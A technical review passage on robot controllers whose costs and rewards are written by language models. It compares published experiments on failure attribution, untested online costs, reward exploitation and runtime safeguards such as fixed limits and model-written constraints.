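In 150 simulated attempts to manipulate a cube, one learned simulator led to 52 failures, 35 of them mismatches. An improved simulator led to 9 failures and 3 mismatches. The comparison between $\hat c$ and $c$ isn't perfectly even, because $\hat c$ comes from the last round of a search and $c$ from the first round of the next one. Some rise from $\hat c$ to $c$ would occur even with perfect physics, though probably not a fivefold one.

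The other 17 failures with the first simulator didn't trigger the test. In those cases, the predicted cost stayed roughly consistent while the task failed, which could mean that the cost was wrong, the search was poor, or the simulator was wrong in the same way both times.

An engineer can test the search by trying another planner with the same simulator, cost and computing budget. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the failure that no planner of this kind can avoid. If one planner fails in 40 percent of attempts and another in 25 percent, at least 15 percentage points of the first planner's failures come from its search. The remaining 25 points may include search failures that a third planner would avoid. This method treats the physics model and the cost as one unit, so it can't show which of them caused a failure. The second planner also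 must not use information from outside the model, because a planner that reached the goal while ignoring the model would provide no evidence about the model.

A cost that stays high throughout an attempt is a sign that the search failed or that terms in the cost conflict. When Cicek and colleagues removed the suggested contact region from the wall flip, the planning cost remained "high and erratic". The planner found a better motion when it had the suggestion, so one did exist. But the suggestion works through a term in the cost, so an engineer could describe restoring it as either helping the search or correcting the cost.

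If two terms conflict, no search can satisfy both. For example, one cost required a four-legged robot to raise its torso to twice the normal height and keep it level, which its legs probably could not do.

Cicek and colleagues write that faulty objectives show up as persistently high rollout costs, or as a mismatch between the intended subgoal and what happens. But when the optimizer exploits a flawed cost, the rollout cost is low, so the first sign doesn't appear.

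### Changing only the cost

The most direct way to test a cost is to replace it and change nothing else. Cicek and colleagues came close to this in their main experiment. A simulated arm attempted six tasks ten times each, with random changes to the objects' positions, masses and friction, and to the sizes of the box and the board. Besides CoRAL and Language to Rewards, the researchers tested two kinds of cost that a human expert wrote for the same MPPI planner. One used a single formula for the whole task, and the other switched formulas at each stage. The expert tuned both in a separate environment and could not adjust them during the test.

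| Task (successes in 10 trials) | Language to Rewards | Expert, single stage | Expert, staged | CoRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cutting board and pick it up | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Pick up a box | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pick and place in clutter | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Push with constant force | 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Flip a box | 4 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Flip a box against a wall | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Total out of 60 | 29 | 41 | 57 | 50 |

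The two expert columns are the best evidence here that a cost can cause failure. On the wall flip, the staged cost succeeded 9 times and the single-stage cost 3 times. The planner could evidently flip the box, so most of the single-stage failures came from the cost. Experts' costs can also have the problem seen in those written by language models. An expert's carefully tuned single formula failed every time on the cutting board, as did Language to Rewards.

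The gap between Language to Rewards and CoRAL on the wall flip, 1 against 7, is harder to interpret because CoRAL also suggests where to touch the object, remembers past successes and revises its costs. Failures can also come from perception. Replacing CoRAL's dedicated pose tracker with position estimates from the vision-language model reduced its score to 0 out of 60. Even picking up a box failed every time, although the robot had no trouble with that task under any cost in the table.

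*Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects* reports a cleaner test on a physical robot. The robot must brace itself and stay braced, and nine cost terms shape this behavior. With only six active, it succeeded in 24 of 43 attempts. With all nine, it succeeded in 15 of 15. If the missing terms made no difference, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 1,200 experiments. The same paper tests physics errors by changing the robot's mass, joint stiffness or friction without updating the planner's model. CEM tolerated errors in stiffness and friction well, but a wrong mass made every planner perform worse.

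### True positions and true physics on the cutting board

An engineer can also replace each estimated input with the true value and see how many failures disappear. Ng recommends this for any system built as a chain of components. Cicek and colleagues did it for CoRAL's cutting-board task.

| Information given to the planner | Successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|
| Estimated positions and physics, physics not corrected | 2 |
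| Estimated positions and physics, physics corrected after failures | 5 |
| True physics | 5 |
| True positions | 7 |
| True positions and true physics | 8 |

They conclude that errors in tracking the objects' positions were the main bottleneck. The tracker's error was below 5 millimetres in 88.2 percent of frames but averaged 13.2 millimetres overall. If that average gives every frame equal weight, the remaining frames were off by at least 7 centimetres on average. These larger errors happened mainly when the gripper touched the board and blocked the camera's view, which is when the planner depends most on an accurate position.

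Two of ten trials failed even with true positions and physics, so those failures must have come from something else, such as the cost, the suggested contact region or the search. The expert's staged cost also succeeded 8 times on this task, apparently without true positions. A better cost may therefore have helped as much as perfect tracking did, which makes it doubtful that tracking was the main bottleneck.

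The improvements also can't be added up to give each cause a share of the failures, because two different fixes might make the same trial succeed. For example, a trial that fails after a brief tracking error might succeed with either a better tracker or a cost that makes the robot wait for the board to settle.

Ten trials can reveal only large differences. If 5 of 10 trials succeed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19 to 81 percent. The next table gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one shown, in either direction, if both conditions had the same true success rate.

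| Comparison | Scores out of 10 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wall flip, expert single stage and expert staged | 3 and 9 | 2% |
| Wall flip, Language to Rewards and CoRAL | 1 and 7 | 2% |
| Wall flip, CoRAL and expert staged | 7 and 9 | 58% |
| Cutting board, worst and best information | 2 and 8 | 2% |
| Cutting board, corrected physics and true positions | 5 and 7 | 65% |

The comparison supporting the claim about tracking is the weakest of the five. It would have needed about 93 trials in each condition to reliably distinguish a 50 percent success rate from a 70 percent one.

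CoRAL also has to make this kind of diagnosis while it runs. After repeated failures, it uses one prompt to have the language model rewrite the cost and another to have it correct the mass and friction. The paper gives no numerical rule for choosing between them. In one test, the researchers deliberately set the board's mass to 2 kilograms instead of 0.25 and its friction to 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the model brought both close to their true values over several rounds. The paper doesn't report a test with correct physics and a planted mistake in the cost, so we don't know how often the model would alter correct physics to compensate for a bad cost.

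### Ten rewards, fifty runs each

The simulated tests of Language to Rewards had fewer possible causes of failure because the planner received the true positions of all objects and apparently used the same simulated physics as the test. The main remaining possibilities are the written reward and the search. GPT-4 randomly varies the rewards it writes for the same instruction, and predictive sampling tries different random motions each time it runs.

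Yu and colleagues sampled ten rewards for each task and ran each one 50 times, or 8,500 runs for each method across the 17 tasks. If $p_i$ is the success rate of reward $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all ten, the variation between single runs splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The first sum measures variation among runs of the same reward, and the second measures variation among rewards. Suppose a task succeeds half the time. If five rewards always work and five never do, the first sum is 0 and the second is 0.25, so success depends entirely on which reward GPT-4 wrote. If all ten rewards work half the time, the first sum is 0.25 and the second is 0, so the variation comes from the planner. A single run of each reward couldn't distinguish these cases.

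Yu and colleagues don't publish this split. They report that their method had a significantly higher success rate than the alternatives on 11 of the 17 tasks and a comparable one on the rest. They also plot the share of tasks that the system can solve if someone samples $N$ rewards and keeps the best. This curve reflects the quality of the written rewards, since it rises only if some work better than others. In the example with five good rewards and five bad ones, the chance of having at least one good reward is 50 percent with one sample and 78 percent with two. Their full method produced a higher curve than the version without the form, so the form evidently improved the rewards themselves.

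### An off-road vehicle that cut a corner

People who set weights by hand have the same difficulties. Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, drove a full-sized all-terrain vehicle with an MPPI planner that compared 825 candidate motions ten times a second. Speed and sideways acceleration had absolute limits. Within them, the planner minimized

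$$K_{\text{track}} \times (\text{average distance from the path}) - K_{\text{progress}} \times (\text{distance covered along the path})$$

The paper prints a plus sign before the progress term, but its description makes clear that the planner should reward progress. The researchers set the tracking weight well above the progress weight to discourage the vehicle from cutting corners.

On a 739-metre course with a target speed of 10 metres per second, the vehicle was following the path closely when the planner switched to a route that cut inside a curve. The vehicle followed that route for about two seconds, heading toward dense vegetation, until the human operator intervened.

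Nye and colleagues ruled out the physics model because the vehicle moved almost exactly as predicted. They conclude that the tracking weight was probably too low, and also that the planner had sampled too few motions, with none close enough to the path. The search failed if staying on the path would have had a lower cost than cutting the corner. Otherwise, the weight was wrong. Scoring the path with the published formula would help decide between the two explanations, but the researchers don't report doing so.

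Blaming the controller was also convenient for the researchers, because their study was meant to show that a new physics model was better. The robot drove the same course with the same cost using three other learned physics models, and none of those runs needed an intervention. There was only one run per model, so the success may have been luck, but it weakens the case for blaming the cost alone. The researchers did list the intervention in their results and publish a frame-by-frame account, which is more than most papers provide.

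### Error breakdowns in VoxPoser and ReKep

Papers on two related systems break down failures by component. In *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes code that marks regions of a three-dimensional grid as places to approach or avoid. For "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", the code gives the handle a high value and the space around the vase a low one. A planner then looks for a good path through the grid and replans five times a second.

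The VoxPoser paper used the true object positions and physics available in simulation to sort errors into perception, dynamics and specification errors. Specification errors include wrong value maps. VoxPoser had fewer of them than two alternatives, according to a chart without printed numbers. Part of this advantage may come from how the paper counted errors, because one alternative turned camera images directly into a cost map, and the paper counted its perception errors as specification errors too.

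On a physical robot, VoxPoser failed in 6 of 50 undisturbed attempts and in 15 of 50 when someone moved objects or otherwise interfered. Most errors came from perception, especially when the system had to detect part of an object. *VLABench* (2024) supports this finding. It tested VoxPoser on a set of simulated robot tasks, first with the true labels of all objects and then with a vision module added. The module improved success on tasks that needed spatial perception but lowered overall performance because it often misidentified objects.

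*ReKep* (2024) provides the best data from physical robots. The system marks points on objects in a camera image, and GPT-4o writes constraints that relate them, such as that a teapot's spout should be above the cup. An optimizer finds the motion while a tracker follows the points. Across seven tasks, the robots succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts with automatically generated constraints and in 48 of 70 with constraints written by people. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 times in 1,000.

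Human-written constraints eliminated 17 of the 39 failures, or 44 percent, and left 22. This probably overstates GPT-4o's share, because the people who wrote the constraints apparently also replaced the automatic choice of points. When the researchers inspected failures by hand, the point tracker had caused the most errors, often because something blocked the camera's view. The choice of points and GPT-4o also caused considerable shares. The optimizer caused few errors, which the researchers explain by noting that most of the tasks have many acceptable solutions, so the search rarely has to find a particular one.

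GPT-4o's typical mistake was to refer to the wrong point, which can produce the signature of exploitation. For example, if a constraint places the teapot's handle, rather than its spout, above the cup, the optimizer can satisfy the constraint perfectly while the tea lands on the table.

Even a careful breakdown of failures can hide the original cause. In *M³P-R1*, 30 percent of failures occurred when the language model chose the right planning function but divided the space too coarsely, which made the problem hard or impossible to solve. An engineer who saw only the solver's output would call this a failed search, although the mistake was in the program the model had written.

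### The missing record of harm

These breakdowns explain only failed tasks. A trial in which the arm did damage but still finished the task counts as a success, so nobody examines it for a bad cost.

Averages can also hide rare events. Nye and colleagues point out that easy driving dominates large datasets and masks the unusual failures that matter for safety. They grouped stretches of driving in which similar commands had produced very different motions. Every physics model they tested made its worst errors in the most variable tenth of the data. A comparable test of written costs would search for the scenes where small changes produce the greatest forces or speeds, but the CoRAL and Language to Rewards studies don't describe one.

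There are also few physical trials, with only 60 attempts on a physical arm in CoRAL. Even if none of them caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Researchers also choose which failures to describe, and it is more embarrassing to report that an arm broke something than that it missed a handle.

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no harmful event caused by an MPC cost written by a language model. The search did not cover incident databases, so it can't rule one out.

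An incident report might not establish what caused a failure. To repeat the tests above, investigators would need the exact cost that was running, the planner's predictions and an independent record of the scene. A language model may write that cost for a single request and replace it minutes later, so the most important evidence will be lost unless the robot saves each version.

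## Why is the behavior not reviewed before use, as it is when a reward is used for training?

When a language model writes a reward for training, a program must first use it to train a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot senses into an action. People can inspect that policy in simulation and discard it before a robot uses it. An online optimizer can use a cost as soon as the language model has written it, so a review happens only if the designers add one. Lack of time explains part of the difference, but some useful tests would take only minutes. Reviewing a trained policy also misses some harms, because the review usually measures whether the robot succeeds and not how roughly it moves.

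### Eureka tests 80 rewards before choosing one

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write rewards for training simulated robots. One search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available measurements, then writes 16 rewards.
2. A learning program trains a policy in simulation on each reward that runs.
3. A separate formula, which GPT-4 did not write, scores each policy on the task.
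4. GPT-4 receives the best reward, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
5. After five rounds, the program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.

A search therefore covered 80 rewards and took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The researchers ran five searches for each task and trained five new policies on each final reward. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of the 29 tasks. All of this happened in simulation, where a bad reward could waste computing time but not damage a robot.

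Choosing among many drafts makes the quality of any single draft less important. If each draft reward had a 20 percent chance of being good, 16 independent drafts would have a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁶) of including at least one good reward, though the system would still need a test that can recognize it.

CoRAL normally sends its first cost straight to the planner. The planner runs ten times a second, so a new cost could affect the arm's motion within about a tenth of a second. On the physical arm, each of the six tasks took 9 to 25 seconds on average. A day of review would last about 4,000 times as long as the cutting-board task, which took about 22 seconds.

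| | Eureka | CoRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts before use | 80 per search | 1, unless memory supplies an old cost |
| Test before use | Train a policy on each draft in simulation | None described |
| Measure used to choose | A separate task score | The written cost |
| When the model sees results | After each round of simulated training | After repeated failed attempts at the task |
| What controls the robot | A fixed policy | A planner that keeps replanning |

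How much freedom a language model should have may also depend on whether its work is reviewed before use. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with a version of Language to Rewards that they adapted for training. With 16 samples each, the freely written rewards already did better than rewards built from ready-made terms. Lu and colleagues found the opposite when a model wrote costs for an online planner without feedback from simulation. The two studies used different tasks and language models, so comparing them can't settle the question. But it makes sense that free writing would work better when a test can discard bad drafts, and a fixed library when the first draft goes to the robot.

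### Why an online cost usually skips the test

People use these systems because they want the robot to try a new request immediately. If an arm spent an hour testing cost functions before clearing a plate, the person who asked could clear it faster by hand.

The designer also has little reason to run a long test on a cost function written for a single request. A review that takes a day of computing adds less than nine seconds per use if a factory robot uses the trained policy 10,000 times, but it adds a full day if a household robot uses the cost function only once.

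The same instruction may be given in different scenes. In the earlier vase example, a contact penalty that worked in one scene was too small in a more cluttered one. An owner who tested the robot on a clear table would learn little about how it would behave with a vase there. Training can include many variations of a scene before the policy reaches a robot, whereas a cost written on the spot is used immediately in whatever scene the robot is in.

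It is also harder to say what exactly the test should cover. After training, the policy's network stays fixed, and engineers can run the same network in simulation and on the robot:

$$a_t = \pi(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot senses and $a_t$ is its action. With an online optimizer, the action comes from a new search at every step:

$$a_t = \text{first action of } \operatorname{Plan}(C, \hat M, x_t, U_{\text{prev}}, \xi)$$

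The search depends on the cost $C$, the physics model $\hat M$, the measured state $x_t$, the previous plan $U_{\text{prev}}$ and random numbers $\xi$. In CoRAL, the language model can change both $C$ and $\hat M$ during a task. This complicates testing, but engineers can still run the whole combination many times, as they would to test a policy, if they hold the cost and the planner's settings fixed.

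Rewriting the cost is a more serious problem because a small change can make an earlier test irrelevant. In the vase example, with a contact penalty of 2.1, the straight path costs 16.3 and the detour costs 16, so the arm goes around the vase. Suppose the language model then adds a penalty for elapsed time to make the robot faster. This adds 1 to the straight path and 4 to the longer detour, so the totals become 17.3 and 20, and the arm pushes through the vase. The contact term is unchanged, so someone who reviewed only the changed line could easily miss the effect.

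CoRAL makes revisions mainly in response to failure. In the revision prompt that Cicek and colleagues print, the recent history consists of the object's position and the resulting cost over the last five steps, which is half a second at ten steps a second. The paper also describes a fuller log of states and actions, but the printed prompt contains no contact forces or joint loads, so GPT-4o would have to guess from the object's movement whether the arm had been rough.

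If a rough attempt succeeds, CoRAL doesn't revise the cost. It stores the cost in memory and can reuse it for a similar task without having the language model write a new one. Memory helped, since CoRAL's simulated successes fell from 50 to 42 out of 60 without it. But success is the only test described for storing a cost, so one that completes the task by slamming the object down could stay in use.

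### Rollouts judge motions by the same cost

CoRAL simulates 256 candidate motions in every planning cycle, but this is not a thorough review because the planner ranks the motions only by the written cost. Cicek and colleagues call these rollouts "mental rehearsals" and write that they let the robot anticipate contact forces and the movement of objects. The simulator does calculate these, but if the cost has no force term, the planner ignores the force.

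Consider two rollouts that both put a cup on a shelf in two seconds. One places it gently, and the other hits the shelf with enough force to crack the cup. If the cost measures only the cup's distance from its target, and both follow the same path at the same times, they have the same total cost $S$. Their weights in MPPI are therefore also the same:

$$\frac{w_{\text{hard}}}{w_{\text{gentle}}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{gentle}} - S_{\text{hard}}}{\lambda}\right) = \exp(0) = 1$$

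If the hard placement also gets the cup there slightly sooner, the planner gives it more weight than the gentle one. This can happen even if the simulation predicts the impact perfectly, because nothing in the calculation penalizes the impact.

Simulating more motions doesn't turn this search into a review. Suppose that one random variation in a thousand exploits a flaw in the cost. A batch of 256 contains at least one such motion with a probability of

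$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 23\%$$

while a batch of 2,560 contains one with a probability of about 92 percent. A reviewer who examined more motions would be more likely to catch the flaw. A planner that keeps the cheapest motion, as predictive sampling does, is more likely to execute it. MPPI averages many rollouts, so a single exploit has less influence there, but it still pulls the plan in the wrong direction.

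The rollouts also stop before the task is finished. Each one covers 32 steps, while a cutting-board attempt of about 22 seconds takes around 216 planning cycles. Unless each simulated step is much longer than a planning cycle, no single rollout shows the whole sequence of pushing the board, gripping the handle and lifting. To see the complete behavior before the real arm moves, someone would have to simulate the whole system, with the planner replanning as it would on the robot.

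Eureka's simulated tests are more independent than CoRAL's rollouts because the score comes from a different formula than the reward. If GPT-4 writes a reward that a robot can collect without doing the task, the policy earns a high reward but a low score, and the search can reject it. CoRAL's rollouts have no such separate score, and even the physics they use comes partly from GPT-4o's own estimates.

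### A rehearsal could take minutes

Several research teams have tested costs for online optimizers before use. In Language to Rewards, a person could watch the simulated motion as the planner produced it and ask for changes. The user got the moonwalk this way, over four instructions. Yu and colleagues ran each reward 50 times in simulation to measure success rates, but a robot could run the same kind of test before acting.

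CoRAL's comparison with human experts is even clearer evidence that online planning and advance testing are compatible. The experts tuned their costs before the trials, and their staged version outperformed CoRAL with the same kind of planner. Much of that advantage probably came from the experts' knowledge, so it doesn't measure the value of testing alone.

Rehearsing CoRAL's cutting-board task once would take about as long as doing it. The planner already has to finish each cycle within a tenth of a second, and it does so on the processor of a desktop computer. Simulating one more arm to carry out the chosen actions would add little to the 256 the planner simulates anyway. The number of rehearsals needed depends on how often the cost leads to a harmful motion. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a harm that occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the number of runs $n$ must satisfy

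$$1 - (1-p)^n \ge 0.95$$

The following table applies this to a task that takes 21.6 seconds, with the rehearsals running one after another.

| Harmful runs | Rehearsals needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 21 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 hour 48 minutes |

Ten computers could complete the 59 rehearsals in about two minutes. That would still be too slow for a robot to catch a falling cup, but many people would wait two minutes before letting a robot arm handle their glassware. Rare harms would take much longer to find, and each rewrite of the cost function would require new rehearsals.

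The calculation assumes that the simulation contains the right objects and that something detects the harm. A rehearsal that uses the planner's own physics model will also repeat that model's mistakes. In CoRAL's simulated experiments, however, the planner's internal simulation was separate from the one in which the arm acted. The researchers could have used a similar setup to rehearse a cost before trying it on the physical arm, though they don't describe doing so.

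Reusing costs would make longer tests more practical. A robot that often opens the same drawer could keep one well-tested cost for it, and CoRAL's memory already stores costs for later use. Designers who use a new cost for every request gain flexibility, but they can't test a cost carefully once and then use it many times. The review is therefore missing partly because of how designers choose to use the optimizer.

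### Success scores can favor rough motion

Eureka's review is limited by its separate score. When an arm has to open a cabinet, the score is 1 if the cabinet has opened past a certain point and 0 otherwise. Tearing the cabinet open would count as a success, as it would with the drawer in Language to Rewards. For a humanoid, the score measures how fast the robot moves toward its target but not the load on its knees.

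The advice in Eureka's revision prompt could lead GPT-4 to delete a useful safety term. The advice is to rescale, rewrite or discard any term whose value stays nearly the same throughout training, because the learning program can't optimize it as written. But a penalty for hitting a joint limit would also stay at zero if the robot never hit the limit. Ma and colleagues don't report such a deletion, so this is only an inference from the prompt.

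The humanoid learned a safer and more stable way of running when people gave written feedback in place of the automatic statistics, because they could see a problem that the speed score didn't measure. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the new gait to the original, although it was somewhat slower.

A student project at Stanford compared success with smoothness, using rewards written by GPT-4o for a simulated arm. In one task, the arm had to slide an object to a target. The first reward penalized distance from the target and, very slightly, the size of the action. It gave no bonus for success, so a near miss could receive almost as much reward as a hit. Several rounds of Eureka-style refinement raised the success rate from 14 to 64 percent, and the correlation between an attempt's total reward and its success rose from 0.28 to 0.87. But the share of steps with abrupt changes of action,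 which the students called jerk violations, also rose from 8.8 to 14.3 percent.

In the pick-and-place task, refinement reduced jerk violations from 31.8 to 24.4 percent, so better rewards don't always produce rougher motion. The most successful variant also encouraged the policy to stay close to a reference policy that had learned only from success. It reached 93 percent success, but its jerk violations rose to 57.5 percent. Adding penalties for unsafe motion helped in the sliding task, where violations fell to 4.8 percent and success stayed at 62 percent. In pick-and-place, the same approach cut success to 3 percent.

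The students trained policies and used no online optimizer. They tested each policy in 100 attempts but don't report repeating the training, so chance could explain some of the differences. Their jerk measure tracks changes in commands, not forces on the arm or the object. Still, the results illustrate why a designer should measure rough motion separately from success and test any safety term too.

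### Safety instructions and the first steps on a real robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why choosing rewards by success score can work against safety. A simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, and a reward term that discourages this lowers the score. A search that keeps the highest-scoring reward therefore tends to select rewards without such terms.

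Their remedy was to ask for safety in the prompt. The task was to make a four-legged robot run at 2 metres per second. The added instructions called for a steady torso about 0.34 metres above the ground, smooth leg movements, small changes between actions, and joints that stay away from their limits. GPT-4's final reward multiplies five terms:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|}\; e^{-5|h-0.34|}\; e^{-5\lVert g-g^*\rVert}\; \ell\; e^{-0.1\lVert a-a_{\text{prev}}\rVert}$$

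Here $v$ is forward speed, $h$ is torso height, and $g - g^*$ measures how far the torso tilts. The term $\ell$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The last term decreases as the robot's action $a$ differs more from the previous one.

Multiplying the terms makes it harder to offset a joint-limit violation with better running than it would be in a weighted sum. If one joint passes its limit, the reward for that step is zero, however well the robot is running. This isn't a hard constraint, because the robot could still give up the reward for one step to earn more later. The formula also gives full credit to a joint that presses against its stop without passing the limit, so it doesn't solve the hidden-load problem described earlier.

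The researchers tested the resulting policies on a physical Unitree Go1 robot. They also tried domain randomization, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties during training so that the policy can work on a real robot. GPT-4 chose the ranges, usually guided by tests of how much variation an initial policy could tolerate.

| Reward | Variation in physics during training | Average speed on the robot |
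|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no safety instructions | None | 0 m/s |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | None | 1.21 m/s |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Ranges chosen with guidance | 1.66 m/s |
| GPT-4, with safety instructions | Ranges chosen without guidance | 0.09 m/s |
| Written by people | Ranges chosen by people | 1.32 m/s |

The first two rows suggest that the safety instructions enabled the robot to walk. But Ma and colleagues measured speed and distance, not forces or damage. Their result shows that the instructions helped the policy work outside simulation, but it is only indirect evidence about safety.

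The fourth row shows how much a simulated review can miss. These policies used the same reward as those in the two rows above, and that reward had looked sound and worked in other tests. But the training conditions were wrong, and 15 of the 16 policies moved in a way that the researchers describe as "jerky and dangerous". Many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection.

Some of the selection also happened on the real robot. Each of the 16 policies in a group had trained under different physics, so the researchers could not fairly compare their simulated scores and ran all of them on the robot. In laboratory tests of a harder task, balancing on a yoga ball, they loosely strapped the robot to a support because a policy could still fail on hardware despite the review during training.

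Safety instructions add almost no delay, so designers of online systems could use them too. For example, the CoRAL prompt could ask for cost terms for speed and joint limits. Someone would still have to check the weights, however. Neither Cicek and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues report testing whether such instructions lead to gentler motion.

### Two standard checks that miss the wrong drawer

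A review can also miss a failure that is easy to see. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards from neural networks that use camera footage to score how well a robot followed an instruction. Before trusting such a reward, engineers commonly test whether it scores successful attempts above failed ones and whether the robot succeeds more often after training on it.

The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. A reward model called Robometer passed both checks. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85 percent of the time. Training on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on a true signal of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only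 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

When Luo and colleagues compared only successes with attempts that used the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher about 54 percent of the time, which is close to chance. It looked accurate overall because most failed attempts made little progress, and it scored those low.

They explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but discourages large departures from the original policy. In the ideal case, the new probability of an attempt $\tau$ is

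$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ controls how strongly training favors high scores. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 70 percent of attempts go nowhere and score 0.1, 15 percent open the wrong drawer and score 0.6, and 15 percent open the right one and score 0.65. With $\beta = 0.25$, the shares after training are as follows.

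| Outcome | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little progress | 0.1 | 70% | 22% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Right drawer | 0.65 | 15% | 43% |

Success nearly triples, so the training looks effective, but the robot also chooses the wrong drawer more than twice as often. That error becomes more common because it scores far higher than most of the attempts it replaces, though still lower than choosing the right drawer.

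The problem also appeared on a physical arm. Before training, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of 120 trials. After training on Robometer's scores, it did so in 24.2 percent, though its success rate also rose, from 10.8 to 17.5 percent. When it was trained on the true completion signal instead, it opened the wrong drawer in 10 percent and succeeded in 20 percent.

Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a check that engineers can run before training. They collect attempts from the initial policy, sort them by outcome, and compare the average score of each kind of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, they predict that training will make it more common. The prediction held in all nine studies. In one test, the robot had to stack a particular cube, and the check flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised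 wrong-cube stacks from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and didn't increase them in the other two.

These were learned visual rewards and trained policies, not written costs. But MPPI weights its rollouts with the same kind of exponential, favoring low cost instead of high reward. So an engineer could sort a batch of rollouts by outcome and check whether those that hit an object or strain a joint have a lower average cost than the rest. The engineer would not have to train a policy, and the simulator already records contacts and joint positions. A lower average would be only a warning sign, because MPPI averages actions instead of choosing among finished attempts. The comparison would also cover only the kinds of harm the engineer thought to look for.

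## What can catch or contain a bad cost while the robot is running?

A cost written by a language model usually reaches the planner untested, so most protection has to work while the robot is moving. Engineers can set limits that the language model cannot change, or have it write constraints as well as a cost. A person can correct the robot, and the language model can repair the cost after a failure. A separate program can check each motion, or the planner can treat the cost as an imperfect guide.

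| Safeguard | Flaws it can catch | Flaws it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits and penalties | Missing terms for speed, joint range or known obstacles | Wrong goals, and harms that nobody set a limit for |
| Constraints from the language model | Contact that the optimizer would trade for progress | Constraints that the model omits or gets wrong |
| Human correction | Wrong goals and visibly bad motion | Fast motion and hidden forces |
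| Automatic repair | Costs that make the task fail | Rough motion that succeeds |
| Separate motion check | Predicted collisions and unreachable positions | Unmodeled forces and unseen objects |
| Cautious planning | Situations that the cost's author did not consider | Omissions shared by every plausible cost |

### Fixed limits and penalties

Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, add together three costs:

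$$C = C_{\text{task}} + C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{language}}$$

The base cost penalizes collisions and joint-limit violations, and the planner includes it whatever the user asks for. The language cost comes from a neural network that turns a user's sentence and a camera image into a map of costs. A misunderstood sentence can send the robot to the wrong place, but it can't remove the penalty for exceeding a joint limit.

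The task term can still outweigh that penalty, because the base cost is soft. Suppose engineers penalize crossing a limit by 100 per metre, after checking that no task term gains more than 20 per metre from crossing it. If a language model then writes a task term that gains 1,000 per metre, the optimizer will cross the limit even though the base cost is unchanged. The penalties that Lu and colleagues apply in every stage could fail in the same way if a model were free to choose much larger task weights.

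The base cost also covers less on the physical arm than in simulation. On the physical arm, Sharma and colleagues use it to check only for collisions with the table and rely on the language cost to avoid objects. If nobody mentions a glass, no cost term keeps the arm away from it. Mentioning the glass may not help if it is unfamiliar to the network, which handled instructions about only 4 of 10 unfamiliar objects. The researchers don't report a test without the base cost, so we don't know how many collisions it prevented.

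A hard limit doesn't depend on choosing the right weight. In NARRATE, Ismail and colleagues require every planned gripper position to be above the table, and they cap the gripper's speed. The planner can't exceed that cap to finish sooner, whereas it could move too fast and accept the soft speed penalty in the Language to Rewards hardware tests. In one exchange, a user asked for double the speed and the language model changed the objective. A request like this can't remove the cap, because the cap is separate from the objective.

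CoRAL has a fixed protection below the planner: a control layer that makes the arm yield like a spring. Cicek and colleagues write that this layer "guarantees safety and compliance", which overstates the protection. A spring's force grows with the distance between the arm and its target. At an illustrative stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, a target 2 centimetres inside an obstacle produces 10 newtons of force, and one 10 centimetres inside produces 50. The layer softens a brief bump, but if the cost keeps drawing the target into the obstacle, the arm keeps pushing.

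### Constraints that the language model writes

NARRATE's language model, GPT-4, also writes hard constraints for each step of a task. Ismail and colleagues tested the system with and without these constraints, in 50 simulated runs of each task. The fixed limits presumably applied in both versions.

| Task | Success without | Success with | Failed by collision without | Failed by collision with |
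|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 50% | 92% | 48% | 2% |
| Arrange cubes in an L | 24% | 58% | 66% | 12% |
| Build a pyramid | 32% | 76% | 58% | 2% |
| Clean a plate | 64% | 62% | 10% | 4% |
| Move a wet sponge (two arms) | 64% | 68% | 18% | 16% |
| Cook a steak (two arms) | 0% | 30% | 50% | 30% |

With the constraints, average success across the six tasks rose from 39 to 64 percent, and collision failures fell from 42 to 11 percent. This is the clearest measured benefit of any safeguard in this section. Successful single-arm runs were also faster, taking 23 seconds on average instead of 38, and the gripper traveled 1.7 metres instead of 2.5. When there were no constraints, the researchers had to prompt the model to approach each object from above, which made the paths longer.

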